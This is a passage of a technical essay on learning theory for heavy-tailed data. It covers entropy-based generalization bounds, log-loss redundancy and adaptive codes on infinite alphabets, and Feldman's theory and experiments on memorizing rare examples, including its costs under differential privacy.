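The difference is greatest when the entropy is infinite. Suzuki and Wang give the example of p_k proportional to 1/(k ln² k) for integers k ≥ 2. These weights have a finite sum, so they define a distribution, but the sum of p_k^α is infinite for every α below 1. That leaves only α = 1, where the bound is vacuous at every sample size. Suzuki and Wang call such cases unlearnable.

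A memorizer still learns this distribution, but its error falls only like 1/ln n, as Karlin's results for this borderline case imply. The error reaches 10% after about 4,000 examples and 1% after about 10^24.

The gap also tends to zero for learners other than memorizers. In the total variation bound, the rare inputs contribute a term of order 1/ln n, and the frequent ones add a term of order 1/(ln n)². So uniform convergence over all labelings holds here too, at almost exactly the memorizer's rate.

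"Unlearnable" is a fair description for a 1% error target, since nobody will collect 10^24 examples, but it is misleading for a 10% target and false in the limit of large n. The infinite entropy also has no practical meaning of its own, because for a fixed n the entropy can depend on inputs too rare to affect the learner's error. If we removed every input beyond rank 10^100 and rescaled the probabilities of the rest, the entropy would be finite, but the memorizer's error at any sample size up to 10^24 would hardly change.

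### Random labels

A large network can often fit a training set perfectly even when its labels are random, but it then does no better than guessing on new inputs. A bound based on network size has the same value for correct and random labels, so it cannot explain the difference in performance on new inputs.

Randomizing the labels does change the entropy bound, because Suzuki and Wang apply it to pairs of inputs and labels. With correct labels, each input forms one pair. If the labels are random and there are c equally likely ones, an input with probability p_j forms c pairs with probability p_j/c each. This multiplies the sum that defines the entropy by c^(1−α), so the entropy increases by ln c for every order α. With ten classes, randomizing a tenth of the labels multiplies the half-norm by 3.4, compared with 10 for randomizing all of them.

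Suppose that there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, ten classes and 10,000 training examples. With correct labels, the expected total variation distance is 0.125 and the entropy term √(κ/n) is 0.32. With random labels, there are 10,000 equally likely input-label pairs, about one for each example, so the distance rises to 0.37 and the entropy term rises to 1. When inputs repeat often, these increases are in the right direction, because the learner needs many examples of each input to average out the noise in its labels, and ten per input is too few.

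But the explanation is incomplete, because the gap need not rise when its upper bound does. A rule that always predicts "class 1" has almost no gap under random labels, yet the bound is the same for this rule as for a network that has memorized every label. The gap depends on whether the learner fits the random labels, and the bound does not account for this because it depends only on the data distribution.

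For images, the bound cannot separate the two cases. It is vacuous whenever ln n is below the Shannon entropy. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, ln n is about 11 nats, or 16 bits, which is the entropy of a list of 60,000 equally likely images. Handwritten digits vary in slant, thickness and position in far more ways than that, so the bound is vacuous even with the correct labels, although networks trained on them do generalize. These networks must rely on resemblances between images, which the entropy does not measure because it treats inputs as unrelated.

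### The entropy is hard to measure

Finally, Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that one cannot measure the entropy of real data. In the example with a trillion rare inputs, 99 out of 100 samples of 10,000 examples contain only the common input. Such a sample looks exactly like one from a distribution with a single input, and that distribution has a half-norm of 1 instead of a million.

A finite list of V inputs removes the problem in principle, but estimating the entropy still takes many samples for the orders that the theorem uses. Acharya, Orlitsky and colleagues (2014) derived worst-case sample sizes in *Estimating Renyi Entropy of Discrete Distributions*. Shannon entropy takes on the order of V/ln V samples. Orders α below 1 take roughly V^(1/α), which is V² for the half-norm, or about a million samples for a list of 1,000 inputs. Whole-number orders above 1 take V^(1−1/α), but they give little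 weight to rare inputs and don't enter the bound. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation* (2026) has since closed the remaining gaps between the upper and lower bounds for orders that are not whole numbers.

Measuring the entropy can thus take far more data than learning the labels. A memorizer needs at most about 37V examples for 1% error under any distribution on V inputs, or 37,000 for a list of 1,000. Measuring entropies of lower order takes even more data. For exponential decay, the best α at 10,000 examples is about 0.11, and measuring the entropy of that order takes roughly V^9 examples in the worst case.

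Assuming a power law and estimating γ is easier, but the result is only as reliable as the assumption about inputs the sample doesn't contain. The bound by Cohen and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses only the counts of the examples in the sample. For 10,000 copies of one input, the bound on the gap is 0.01 plus 0.041 for the confidence level. The bound still holds if the distribution also contains a trillion rare inputs, because their total probability is too small to matter.

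## Logarithmic loss: the cost of rare inputs in bits

The bounds so far assume a loss between 0 and 1, so an unseen input can add at most its own probability to the error. Developers train language models on logarithmic loss, or log loss, which has no upper limit. The model gives a probability to every possible next word, and its loss in bits is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the word that came next. The loss is 1 bit when q = 1/2, about 10 bits when q = 1/1,000, and infinite when q = 0. The model now has to predict the rare input instead of labeling it. The theory below ignores context and treats each word as an independent draw with probabilities p_j.

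Suppose a word has probability one in a million and never occurred in training. A learner that gives it probability 10^(−30) loses about 100 bits when the word appears, which adds 0.0001 bits to the expected loss. A learner that gives it probability zero has an infinite expected loss, even though the word appears only about once in a million words. Using each input's share of the sample as its predicted probability gives every unseen input probability zero. These shares converge to the true probabilities in total variation distance for every distribution, yet the expected log loss is infinite as long as any input is missing from the sample.

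Log loss thus connects the two meanings of "heavy-tailed", because many rare inputs can produce enormous losses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), who study reward scores, point out in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that standard information-theoretic bounds suit bounded or similarly well-behaved losses and can fail for heavy-tailed ones. For log loss, this problem comes from not knowing the p_j. If a predictor uses the true p_j, then under a power law the chance that its loss exceeds t bits falls like 2^(−t(γ−1)/γ), so it halves with every 2 extra bits at γ = 2 and with every 11 at γ = 1.1.

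### Redundancy

Even a predictor that knows the p_j has an expected loss per example equal to the Shannon entropy, measured here in bits. Redundancy is the total extra loss over n examples for a predictor that doesn't know them.

The term comes from data compression. A code that uses ℓ bits for a message corresponds to a predictor that gives the message probability 2^(−ℓ). Conversely, arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a code whose lengths almost exactly match the predictor's probabilities. *Universal Compression of Power-Law Distributions* (Falahatgar, Jafarpour and colleagues, 2015) uses this equivalence to treat compression and sequential prediction as one problem.

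For a list of V inputs and large n, the best possible redundancy is about (V − 1)/2 × log₂ n bits. A sample of n examples determines a probability only to a relative precision of about 1/√n, and writing a number to that precision takes about log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits. With 1,000 inputs and a million examples, the total is about 10,000 bits, or 0.01 bits per example.

When the list of possible inputs is infinite, no single predictor's redundancy per example tends to zero for every distribution. Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat (2008), in *Coding on countably infinite alphabets*, trace this result to Kieffer (1978). A predictor has to spread its probability over infinitely many inputs that may still appear, so it must give most of them almost none, and some distribution makes those inputs likely enough to keep the redundancy from tending to zero.

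Guarantees therefore need a restricted class of distributions. An envelope class contains every distribution with p_j ≤ f(j) for all j, where f is a given decay curve. The index j is a fixed label given to the predictor in advance, not a rank it would have to learn. The redundancy of the class is the smallest redundancy that a single predictor can guarantee for every distribution in the class.

Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat prove that this redundancy is finite exactly when f(1) + f(2) + … is finite, and that the redundancy per example then tends to zero as the number of examples grows. Under the envelope 1/j, which corresponds to Zipf's law with infinitely many words, the redundancy is infinite even for a single example.

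Other classes can have finite redundancy that doesn't shrink to zero per example as the sample grows. In one example, each distribution has two inputs, a common one and input k, which has probability 1/log₂ k. The predictor doesn't know k, so identifying input k when it first appears takes about log₂ k bits. For very large k, it appears in a sample of n examples with probability about n/log₂ k, so identifying it adds about n bits in expectation, or one bit per example at every sample size. *Tail redundancy and its characterization of compression of memoryless sources* (2018) proves a general version, in which the redundancy per example approaches the number of bits needed to describe the tails of the distributions.

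### Power-law and exponential envelopes

We can estimate the redundancy of an envelope class one input at a time. If f(j) is at least 1/n, input j can occur up to n f(j) times in expectation, and learning its probability takes roughly ½ log₂(n f(j)) bits. A rarer input costs at most about 1.44 n f(j) bits. Acharya, Jafarpour and colleagues (2014), in *Universal Compression of Envelope Classes*, prove that the sum of such terms, computed exactly, gives the redundancy to within a multiple of log₂ n. (They measure redundancy on the least favorable sample, which is at least as large as the expected value.)

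Take an exponential envelope f(j) = C r^j. About log₂ n / log₂(1/r) inputs have f(j) ≥ 1/n, and their costs fall evenly from ½ log₂ n to zero. The total is

(log₂ n)² / (4 log₂(1/r)).

Bontemps (2008), in *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets*, proves that this is the correct leading term, including its constant factor, whenever C exceeds 1/r²; C affects only smaller terms. Earlier upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of four.

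Under a power-law envelope f(j) = C j^(−γ), the first J = (Cn)^(1/γ) inputs have f(j) ≥ 1/n. These inputs add an average of about 0.72γ bits each to the redundancy, regardless of sample size, and the rarer inputs together add a total of the same order as the first J combined. The redundancy therefore grows like n^(1/γ).

Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat had bounded it from both sides. For the upper bound, they cut the list at some rank u, count ½ log₂ n bits for each input before the cut, and add a number of bits proportional to the total probability of the inputs after it. The best u gives n^(1/γ) (log₂ n)^(1−1/γ), and Acharya and colleagues later showed that the logarithmic factor is unnecessary.

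The lower bound uses a source whose labels are grouped into pairs. The k-th pair has probability proportional to k^(−γ), and a coin toss decides which of its two labels gets all of that probability. A predictor has no information about the result until the pair first appears, so it loses one bit on average at that appearance. The redundancy is therefore at least the expected distinct count, if the envelope is high enough to allow either label. Dividing this count by n gives the time-averaged missing mass.

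The next table compares the envelopes 4/j² and 8 × 2^(−j). The power-law totals are sums of the terms given by Acharya and colleagues, and the exponential totals come from Bontemps's formula. The missing mass is for the distributions used earlier, which lie under these envelopes.

| | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law envelope, total | 560 bits | 5,600 bits |
| Power-law envelope, per example | 0.056 bits | 0.0056 bits |
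| Missing mass, γ = 2 | 0.0069 | 0.00069 |
| Exponential envelope, total | 44 bits | 99 bits |
| Exponential envelope, per example | 0.0044 bits | 0.0001 bits |
| Missing mass, p_j = 2^(−j) | 0.00014 | 0.0000014 |

The redundancy under the power law is 13 times that under exponential decay at the smaller sample size and 57 times at the larger one. These figures are approximate because the terms that Bontemps's formula omits could add about 20 bits, and the expected redundancy under the power-law envelope may be lower than the table lists. The pairing argument shows that it is at least 138 bits at n = 10,000.

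Reaching an average loss of 0.01 bits per example takes about 320,000 examples under the power-law envelope and 3,450 under the exponential one. For 0.001 bits, the numbers are 32 million and 64,000.

Under a power law, the excess log loss per example falls like n^(−(γ−1)/γ), the same rate as the missing mass, so log loss raises the constant but not the exponent. Under exponential decay, it falls like (log₂ n)²/n, whereas the missing mass falls like 1/n. One of the two logarithms comes from averaging over the whole sample, including the early examples, where the loss is higher. The excess loss on the next example alone is of order (log₂ n)/n. The other logarithm comes from the number of frequent inputs, because the predictor still has a slightly wrong probability for each of them. A memorizer's error has no such term, because one example is enough to learn a noise-free label.

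A slowly decaying exponential can again require more bits than a power law at moderate sample sizes. With r = 0.99, Bontemps's formula gives about 3,000 bits at 10,000 examples, five times as many as under the power-law envelope. The power-law envelope requires more bits only when n is in the millions.

### Smoothing

Smoothing means moving some predicted probability from the inputs in the sample to those outside it, so that no input has probability zero. The oldest method, due to Laplace, adds one to every count. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, which most of the codes below use, adds one half. On a list of V inputs, an input that occurred x times then gets probability

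(x + ½)/(n + V/2).

Suppose that ten draws from a list of ten inputs contain four different inputs, with counts 5, 3, 1 and 1. Adding 0.5 to each of the ten counts gives the most common input a probability of 5.5/15 ≈ 0.37 instead of 0.5, and each of the six unseen inputs a probability of 0.5/15 ≈ 0.033. The loss on an unseen input is then 4.9 bits instead of infinite.

Smoothing can also bound log loss. If a predictor spreads 1% of its probability evenly over 32,000 word fragments, its loss on any fragment is at most 21.6 bits, and the smoothing adds at most 0.015 bits per example. The earlier uniform convergence bounds then hold when multiplied by 21.6. For γ = 2 and 10,000 examples, the expected worst gap of 0.020 becomes at most 0.43 bits.

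Smoothing by a fixed amount works badly when there are many more possible inputs than examples. With a million possible inputs and 10,000 examples from a power law with γ = 2, adding one half to every count gives unseen inputs 98% of the probability, although their true total is 0.7%. The estimated probability of each common input is then 51 times smaller than its share of the sample, which adds 5.7 bits to the loss on almost every example.

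*Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* analyzes this trade-off and shows that adding one to every count is optimal among methods that don't depend on the desired confidence level. When the list of possible inputs is longer than the sample, the paper uses the data to choose the amount of smoothing, and the resulting error depends on two measures of how many inputs effectively matter.

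### Codes that adapt to the tail

A predictor designed for one envelope needs to know γ or r. An adaptive code is a single method that performs about as well on each envelope class in a collection as the best code designed for that class. The main difficulty is deciding which inputs to treat as frequent.

Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat's code applies the add-one-half rule to labels below a cutoff. For a label above it, the code sends an "escape" symbol and then spells out the label with a general-purpose code for whole numbers, which takes about 18 bits for label 1,000. The right cutoff grows like n^(1/γ). If γ is unknown, the code first scans the data and sets the cutoff in proportion to the number of distinct labels, which grows at the same rate. The redundancy is then within a factor of order log₂ n of the best possible. This works when the frequencies follow a power law, but can fail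 when a power law is only an upper bound on them.

Bontemps, Boucheron and Gassiat (2012), in *About Adaptive Coding on Countable Alphabets*, study a code that needs no scan because it uses the largest label so far as its cutoff. It matches the best possible redundancy, including the constant, for exponential and lighter envelopes. But under a power law with γ = 2, the largest label among 10,000 examples is typically around 9,000, while only about 138 different inputs occur, so the code spreads its probability over thousands of labels that never appear. In a later paper with the same title, Boucheron, Gassiat and Ohannessian (2014) use a lower cutoff, also computed from the data, and come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible redundancy for power laws.

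The code in *Pattern Coding Meets Censoring* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Gassiat, 2016) has no cutoff. It treats every input as rare the first time and as frequent from then on. When an input first occurs, the code sends the escape symbol and spells out the label. After that, it sends the input's position in the order of discovery. Without the labels, "abracadabra" becomes 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 2 3 1, where 0 is the escape symbol. For exponential envelopes and for power laws with any γ above 1, its redundancy is within a factor of order log log n of the best possible, and the code needs no advance information about which applies.

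The escape probability in this code is roughly the distinct count divided by n. Under a power law, that is γ times the Good-Turing estimate, so at γ = 2 the code gives new inputs twice the probability it should. This overestimate adds only about 0.003 bits per example to the loss at n = 10,000. An escape probability that was always about 1/n would be far too low.

These adaptive codes don't require γ in advance, but they still benefit when small labels tend to be the frequent ones. Words have no such natural order, as Falahatgar and colleagues point out, since words starting with "a" are not more common than others. If the shape of the power law is known but not which of V inputs are the frequent ones, and V exceeds n, the redundancy rises to order n^(1/γ) log₂ V.

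Falahatgar and colleagues explain the extra factor with a simple code that sends the number of distinct inputs, then which inputs occurred, then how often each did. For 10,000 examples with 138 distinct inputs out of a million possible ones, the three parts take about 13, 1,960 and 1,040 bits, so about two thirds of the bits go to identifying the inputs. They also cite results on the pattern alone, meaning the order of first appearances and repeats without the identities. Its redundancy grows only like n^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, for every distribution over any set of possible inputs, even an infinite one. Under log loss, a learner therefore needs few extra bits to predict that a new input is coming and many more to predict which one it will be.

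## Memorization: when fitting single rare examples is needed for low error

A memorizer fits every training example, including singletons. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proves that this can be the only way to reach the lowest possible error when frequencies have a heavy tail. Traditional statistical advice is to accept some training mistakes and keep to the general pattern, because a learner that fits every odd example is probably fitting noise. Large neural networks, however, typically fit 95–100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, while often reaching only 50–80% accuracy on new data.

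### What counts as memorizing a label

Feldman defines the memorization of a training example's label as the probability that a learner predicts that label when trained with the example, minus the probability when trained without it. If a network labels a blurred photograph "bee" in 95% of the training runs that include it and 20% of those that don't, the memorization is 0.75. For an ordinary photograph of a bee, the two figures might be 99% and 98%. The network then fits the label with almost no memorization, because the other photographs are enough for it to predict "bee".

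The average memorization over all training examples equals the expected generalization gap, apart from a negligible difference due to training on n − 1 rather than n examples. For example, a network with 100% accuracy on its training data and 75% on new data has an average memorization of 0.25. So if low error requires memorization, it also requires a large generalization gap.

### What it costs to skip a singleton

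Feldman starts with V possible inputs, each with one correct label. The learner knows a list of possible frequencies but not which input has which. Each input gets a frequency chosen at random from the list, and the frequencies are then rescaled to sum to 1. Labels and frequencies are independent, so a label gives no information about how common its input is.

Suppose that an input has occurred exactly once in n examples. An input with frequency p does so with probability n p(1 − p)^(n−1), so by Bayes' rule the expected probability that this input comes next is

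τ₁ = E[p²(1 − p)^(n−1)] / E[p(1 − p)^(n−1)],

where E is the average over the possible frequencies. A learner that mislabels the input adds τ₁ to its expected error. Its error therefore exceeds the best achievable error by at least τ₁ times the number of singletons it gets wrong. Inputs that occur twice, three times and so on add similar terms. The result holds for every individual sample, and the comparison is with the best possible learner, not with the best hypothesis in some class.

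An example adapted from Feldman shows why the learner can't fit only the useful singletons. Let 5,000 inputs have probability 1/10,000 each, and let 50 million others share the remaining half of the probability equally. A sample of 10,000 examples then contains about 1,840 singletons from the small group and 5,000 from the large one. Fitting a singleton from the small group lowers the error by 1/10,000, and fitting one from the large group lowers it by 1/100,000,000. The learner can't tell which of these 6,840 inputs, each seen once, come from the small group, so it has to fit them all to be right on the useful ones. Here τ₁ is 0.27/n, and getting every singleton wrong adds 18 percentage points to the error. A learner that knew the frequencies could ignore the 5,000 outliers with almost no increase in error.

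If the 5,000 inputs of the small group are replaced with 50 inputs of probability 1/100, each of these occurs about a hundred times, so practically all singletons are outliers. τ₁ drops to 1/n², and missing every singleton raises the error by only 0.005 percentage points, although singletons still make up half the sample. Memorization is valuable only if inputs with frequencies near 1/n carry a substantial share of the probability. Feldman proves that τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the total probability of the inputs with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. Conversely, if no frequency lies between some θ ≤ 1/(2n) and a moderate multiple of 1/n, then τ₁ is at most 2θ.

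### The cost under particular distributions

For Zipf's law with V = n = 50,000, the frequencies are p_j = 1/(H j) with H ≈ 11.4, so the expected count u = n p_j is at least 1/H ≈ 0.088. About (n/H) du/u² inputs have expected counts between u and u + du, and each is a singleton with probability u e^(−u). The expected number of singletons is therefore n/H times the integral of e^(−u)/u from 0.088 to infinity. The integral is 1.94, which gives about 8,500 singletons, or 17% of the sample. Their probabilities u/n have an expected sum of 0.080, and dividing that by 8,500 gives τ₁ ≈ 0.47/n, the value Feldman reports.

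A learner that guesses among ten labels on every singleton thus has an error about 7 percentage points above the best learner's 15%. With two labels, its error is about 4 points above the best learner's 8.5%. The general lower bound gives only 0.03/n here, so it scales correctly with n but understates the error added per unfitted singleton about 15-fold.

The same integrals give an average singleton probability of about (γ − 1)/(γn) under a power law and about 1/n under exponential decay. The table uses 50,000 examples throughout.

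| Distribution | Singletons | Average probability of a singleton | Error added by missing them all | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, p_j = 2^(−j) | 1.4 | 1.0/n | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| Power law, γ = 2 | 155 | 0.50/n | 0.0015 | 0.0031 |
| Power law, γ = 1.5 | 1,280 | 0.33/n | 0.0085 | 0.026 |
| Power law, γ = 1.1 | 20,900 | 0.09/n | 0.038 | 0.42 |
| Zipf's law, 50,000 words | 8,500 | 0.47/n | 0.080 | 0.17 |

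Under exponential decay, fitting each singleton lowers the error a lot, but there are only one or two of them. With γ = 1.1 there are thousands, and most are so rare that fitting them hardly matters individually. Leaving them all unfitted still adds 3.8 percentage points of error, on top of a missing mass of 42% that memorization cannot reduce. The added error is highest for Zipf's law with a finite vocabulary, because its list ends before the inputs become much rarer than 1/n.

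These totals hold for each fixed distribution, without assuming that its frequencies were drawn at random from a prior. This partly answers the objection that real data have one fixed distribution. The prior is needed only for the stronger conclusion that no learner can tell which singletons are worth fitting. A learner with other clues to rarity, such as obvious corruption in a photograph, could safely skip some singletons.

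### Why a bound on the gap is a poor guide

A common way to choose among learners is to minimize the training loss plus a bound on the generalization gap. Feldman points out that this would fit no singletons, because memorizing one more example lowers the training loss by at most 1/n but raises the usual complexity measures by about as much. The bound must also hold when every singleton is an outlier, and fitting outliers does not help.

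The total variation bound avoids this problem because it gives every labeling the same allowance, so it favors the hypothesis with the lowest training loss. For the same reason, it cannot show that a learner with a smaller gap is worse.

### From repeated inputs to similar ones

Two photographs are almost never identical, so fitting one exactly helps only if it also affects predictions on others. Feldman therefore replaces single inputs with subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle, and assumes that all members of a subpopulation share a label. The learner must also make similar predictions on a training example and the rest of its subpopulation. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how similar these predictions are, and the added error from an unfitted singleton becomes λτ₁.

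A nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has λ = 1 if the subpopulations are far enough apart. For linear classifiers with a wide margin, Feldman proves that λ is close to 1 in an example where the number of dimensions is of order n². For 50,000 examples, that is billions of dimensions, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't describe real data. For neural networks, he gives reasons to expect a high λ but no proof.

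In *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) study a version in which the points in each subpopulation are normally distributed. A linear classifier cannot get below a certain error in this setting, but a nonlinear classifier that can memorize does. The difference shrinks as the tail gets shorter, both in theory and in their experiments.

### Experiments with image classifiers

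*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested these ideas on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Measuring memorization directly would mean retraining many times without each image, which takes millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks per dataset (2,000 for ImageNet), each on a random 70% of the data. For any image, they could then compare the networks that had trained on it with those that had not.

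About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The difference is modest, but the memorized images included many mislabeled and ambiguous ones, which should contribute little to accuracy.

Feldman and Zhang's test of individual images is more convincing. If memorized examples represent rare subpopulations, each should help with a few particular test images and not affect the rest. They looked for pairs of a training image and a test image in which the training image had a memorization of at least 0.25 and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 pairs involve 8.9% of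 the test images, and 87% of those images depend strongly on only one training image.

They then removed the CIFAR-100 training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and trained again. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the test images in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which explains nearly all of the overall loss. Some of the effect comes from how CIFAR-100 was assembled, since it contains near-duplicates and photographs from the same series. But pairs of this kind mostly have influences above 40 points, and more than 80% of all the pairs are below that.

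For language, the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* cites work by Zheng and Jiang that reached similar conclusions. More recent image experiments have given mixed results. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image a second, random label and added an output layer to predict it. The layer can succeed only if the network's internal representation still identifies individual images. In a network trained on ImageNet with the correct labels, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, with 100,000 possible labels to choose from.

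Becker and colleagues then penalized the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. This raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100 for two kinds of network. They attribute the drop to CIFAR-100 having too few examples of each subpopulation for shared features to replace individual ones. Consistent with this, the penalty stopped helping when they trained on small parts of ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet with long-tailed class sizes, the network with the penalty could no longer predict the rare classes correctly.

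The accuracy gain on the full ImageNet fits the theory least well, but it does not show that a network without memorization would be better. The penalty applied only to the last layer, and the random labels became easier to recover from several earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues penalized all twelve layers, memorization fell throughout the network and the accuracy gain disappeared.

### Memorized features in new combinations

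Feldman's τ₁ measures only the benefit of memorizing an example when the same subpopulation appears again. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show that a memorized feature can also help with feature combinations that never occurred in training.

In their model, every input contains a few features from a long list, and the output is the sum of the features' weights, each with a plus or minus sign. Suppose a learner already knows from many examples that a common feature has weight 2. If one example contains this feature and a rare one, and its output is 5, the rare feature must have weight 3. If another example shows that a second rare feature has weight 4, the learner can predict 7 for an input with both rare features, although it has never seen them together. After learning a hundred rare features this way, it can predict the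 output for any of their 4,950 pairs.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this works for most features that appear in the sample, because few examples contain more than one rare feature. If the probability that feature j is present falls like j^(−γ), with γ > 1, the squared error decreases like n^(−(γ−1)/γ), ignoring logarithms. This is the memorizer's rate, and the same bound holds for inputs constructed to contain chosen rare features. With noisy outputs, each such feature that appeared only once adds about the noise variance to the error, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof for noisy outputs requires γ > 2.

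They also trained networks to add up three handwritten digits. The training data included ten characters from other alphabets, each with a value from 0 to 9 and shown only once. The test inputs combined two of these characters. Networks that processed each image separately and then combined the results had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18 if they memorized the training data, and between 0.64 and 2.87 with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorization. A network that processed the three images jointly had a loss of about 23 either way, so memorization helped only when the architecture could combine memorized examples.

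The test reused the same ten character images, so it measured how well the model recalls and combines them, but not whether it recognizes a rare character in someone else's handwriting. Zhou and colleagues also note that memorization can hurt composition, for instance if a rare feature is mislabeled or happens to appear alongside an unrelated one.

### Image generators

A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. During training, it learns to recover clean images from noisy ones at many noise levels. A model that minimized its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images, so diffusion models generate new images only because training does not minimize the loss perfectly.

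*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) adapts Feldman's theorem to this setting. At each noise level, the model's error is at least its error on unseen subpopulations plus τ₁ times its error on those seen once. At low noise the subpopulations remain distinct, so τ₁ is as large as in classification and the model has to memorize. At high noise they merge into a few common ones, so τ₁ is small and memorization reduces error little. The paper analyzes normally distributed subpopulations, which merge only at very high noise. Two subpopulations with a total variation distance of 0.8 still have a distance of 0.1 when noise makes up 99% of the variance.

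Their training method uses the clean images only at low noise. At high noise, it replaces each image with a fixed noisy copy. The table shows results for photographs of faces. Image quality is measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). Near-copies are generated images with a similarity above 0.9 to some training image.

| Training images | Quality, standard method | Quality, new method | Near-copies, standard | Near-copies, new |
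|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 16.21 | 15.05 | 48% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 12.26 | 11.3 | 34% | 7.5% |
| 3,000 | 6.42 | 6.46 | 0.46% | 0.42% |

Much of the copying by image generators trained on little data is therefore unnecessary. With 3,000 training images, the two methods differ little because the standard method already makes few near-copies. Training on noisy images also did little on its own for a text-to-image model, lowering the average similarity to the nearest training image only from 0.378 to 0.373. Certain prompts lead such a model to a particular training image whatever noise it starts from, and noisy training images don't prevent that.

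### Noisy labels

Feldman extends the theorem to data with some wrong labels by multiplying the error added by each unfitted singleton by a margin, which is the probability that its observed label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. Suppose there are ten classes, no pattern in the labels, and a 20% chance that a random label replaces the true one. The observed label is then correct with probability 0.82 and each alternative with probability 0.02, so the margin is 0.8. Not fitting a singleton therefore adds 80% as much error as it would if all labels were correct, and the best learner still fits it, even though it will memorize some wrong labels.

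Memorization is needed for low error on inputs about which the learner has no other information. If a mislabeled example belongs to a subpopulation with many other examples, the learner can infer the correct label from those, and memorizing the wrong label increases error. When Becker and colleagues corrupted some of the ImageNet labels, the penalty on memorization improved accuracy substantially.

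### When learned features make memorization unnecessary

The theorem also assumes that a singleton's label is hard to predict from the rest of the data. A learner with better features may predict the label without having seen the example, and then fitting the example involves no memorization.

One experiment by Feldman and Zhang appears to support this only because the memorization had already occurred in the network's features. They trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation fixed, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images then had a memorization of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the entire network. The representation had already been trained on all of those images, so it placed the memorized ones near others of their class.

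Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's predictions, can reduce memorization while improving generalization. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) finds that students generalized better than models that received ordinary fine-tuning, and memorized 2.4 times less of a web text collection and 2.1 times less of a Wikipedia collection. For image generators, *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that students memorize far less than their teachers, but that image quality improves only if the teacher does not memorize severely.

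These results are compatible with the theorem because a student learns from more than its n examples. The teacher's predictions also give it information from the teacher's own training. Distillation shows that the final model need not memorize much, but not that it could have reached the same accuracy without a teacher.

### The cost to private learning

Memorization can expose the people described in the training data, because an attacker may be able to tell whether a record was in the data, or even extract it. The usual protection is differential privacy, which requires that changing one training example multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most a fixed factor (plus a small allowance, ignored here).

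That requirement limits memorization. With ten equally likely labels and no pattern, a private learner with a factor of 2 predicts a singleton's label correctly with probability at most 2 × 1/10, or 20%. The limit is 40% for two examples of the same subpopulation and 80% for three, and with four or more there is no limit. In the example of Zipf's law with 50,000 words, the limit on singletons alone lowers accuracy by at least 6.4 percentage points. Better private training methods cannot avoid this loss as long as the labels are unpredictable.

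Better methods could recover part of the accuracy that private training loses in practice. Feldman cites private networks from 2017 that reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.2% for the same networks trained without privacy. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy was 82.7% with privacy and 92.8% without it.

Networks store more than labels, and this too may be unavoidable for rare inputs. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) study a model trained to recognize a cluster of points in d dimensions from m examples. They measure how much information the model contains about those examples beyond what it contains about the cluster. If the points are normally distributed, any accurate model retains at least on the order of d/m bits, and simple methods come close to this limit for m up to about √d. If every coordinate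 is instead +1 or −1, almost no such information is necessary once m exceeds roughly √d ln d. More data per cluster therefore reduces the memorization needed, but under a power law a larger sample keeps adding new clusters with a single example.

Limiting memorization reduces accuracy more for some groups of people than for others. Feldman considers ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and caps memorization at 0.5, which raises error as much as a privacy factor of 6 does. With 50,000 examples, the error rises by 1.5 percentage points above the optimal 1.8%. With 10,000 examples, it rises by 3.5 points above the optimal 11.3%. If one data set contained two such groups of these sizes, the smaller group would start with a higher error and lose more than twice as much accuracy under the same cap. Feldman mentions loosening the privacy setting for the smaller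 group as one remedy, but this would put its members at greater risk of exposure.

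## Learning rare inputs from common ones, and choosing what to sample

The sample sizes so far rest on the assumptions that one input's label gives no information about another's and that training inputs are drawn at random from the same distribution as test inputs. Dropping either assumption can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs.

### A short rule needs the same data under every tail

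Suppose the labels follow a rule that a short computer program can express, such as "the number is even". Fix a programming language before seeing any data, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for a given rule. If no program is the beginning of another, then the sum of 2^(−K) over all rules is at most 1, by the Kraft inequality.

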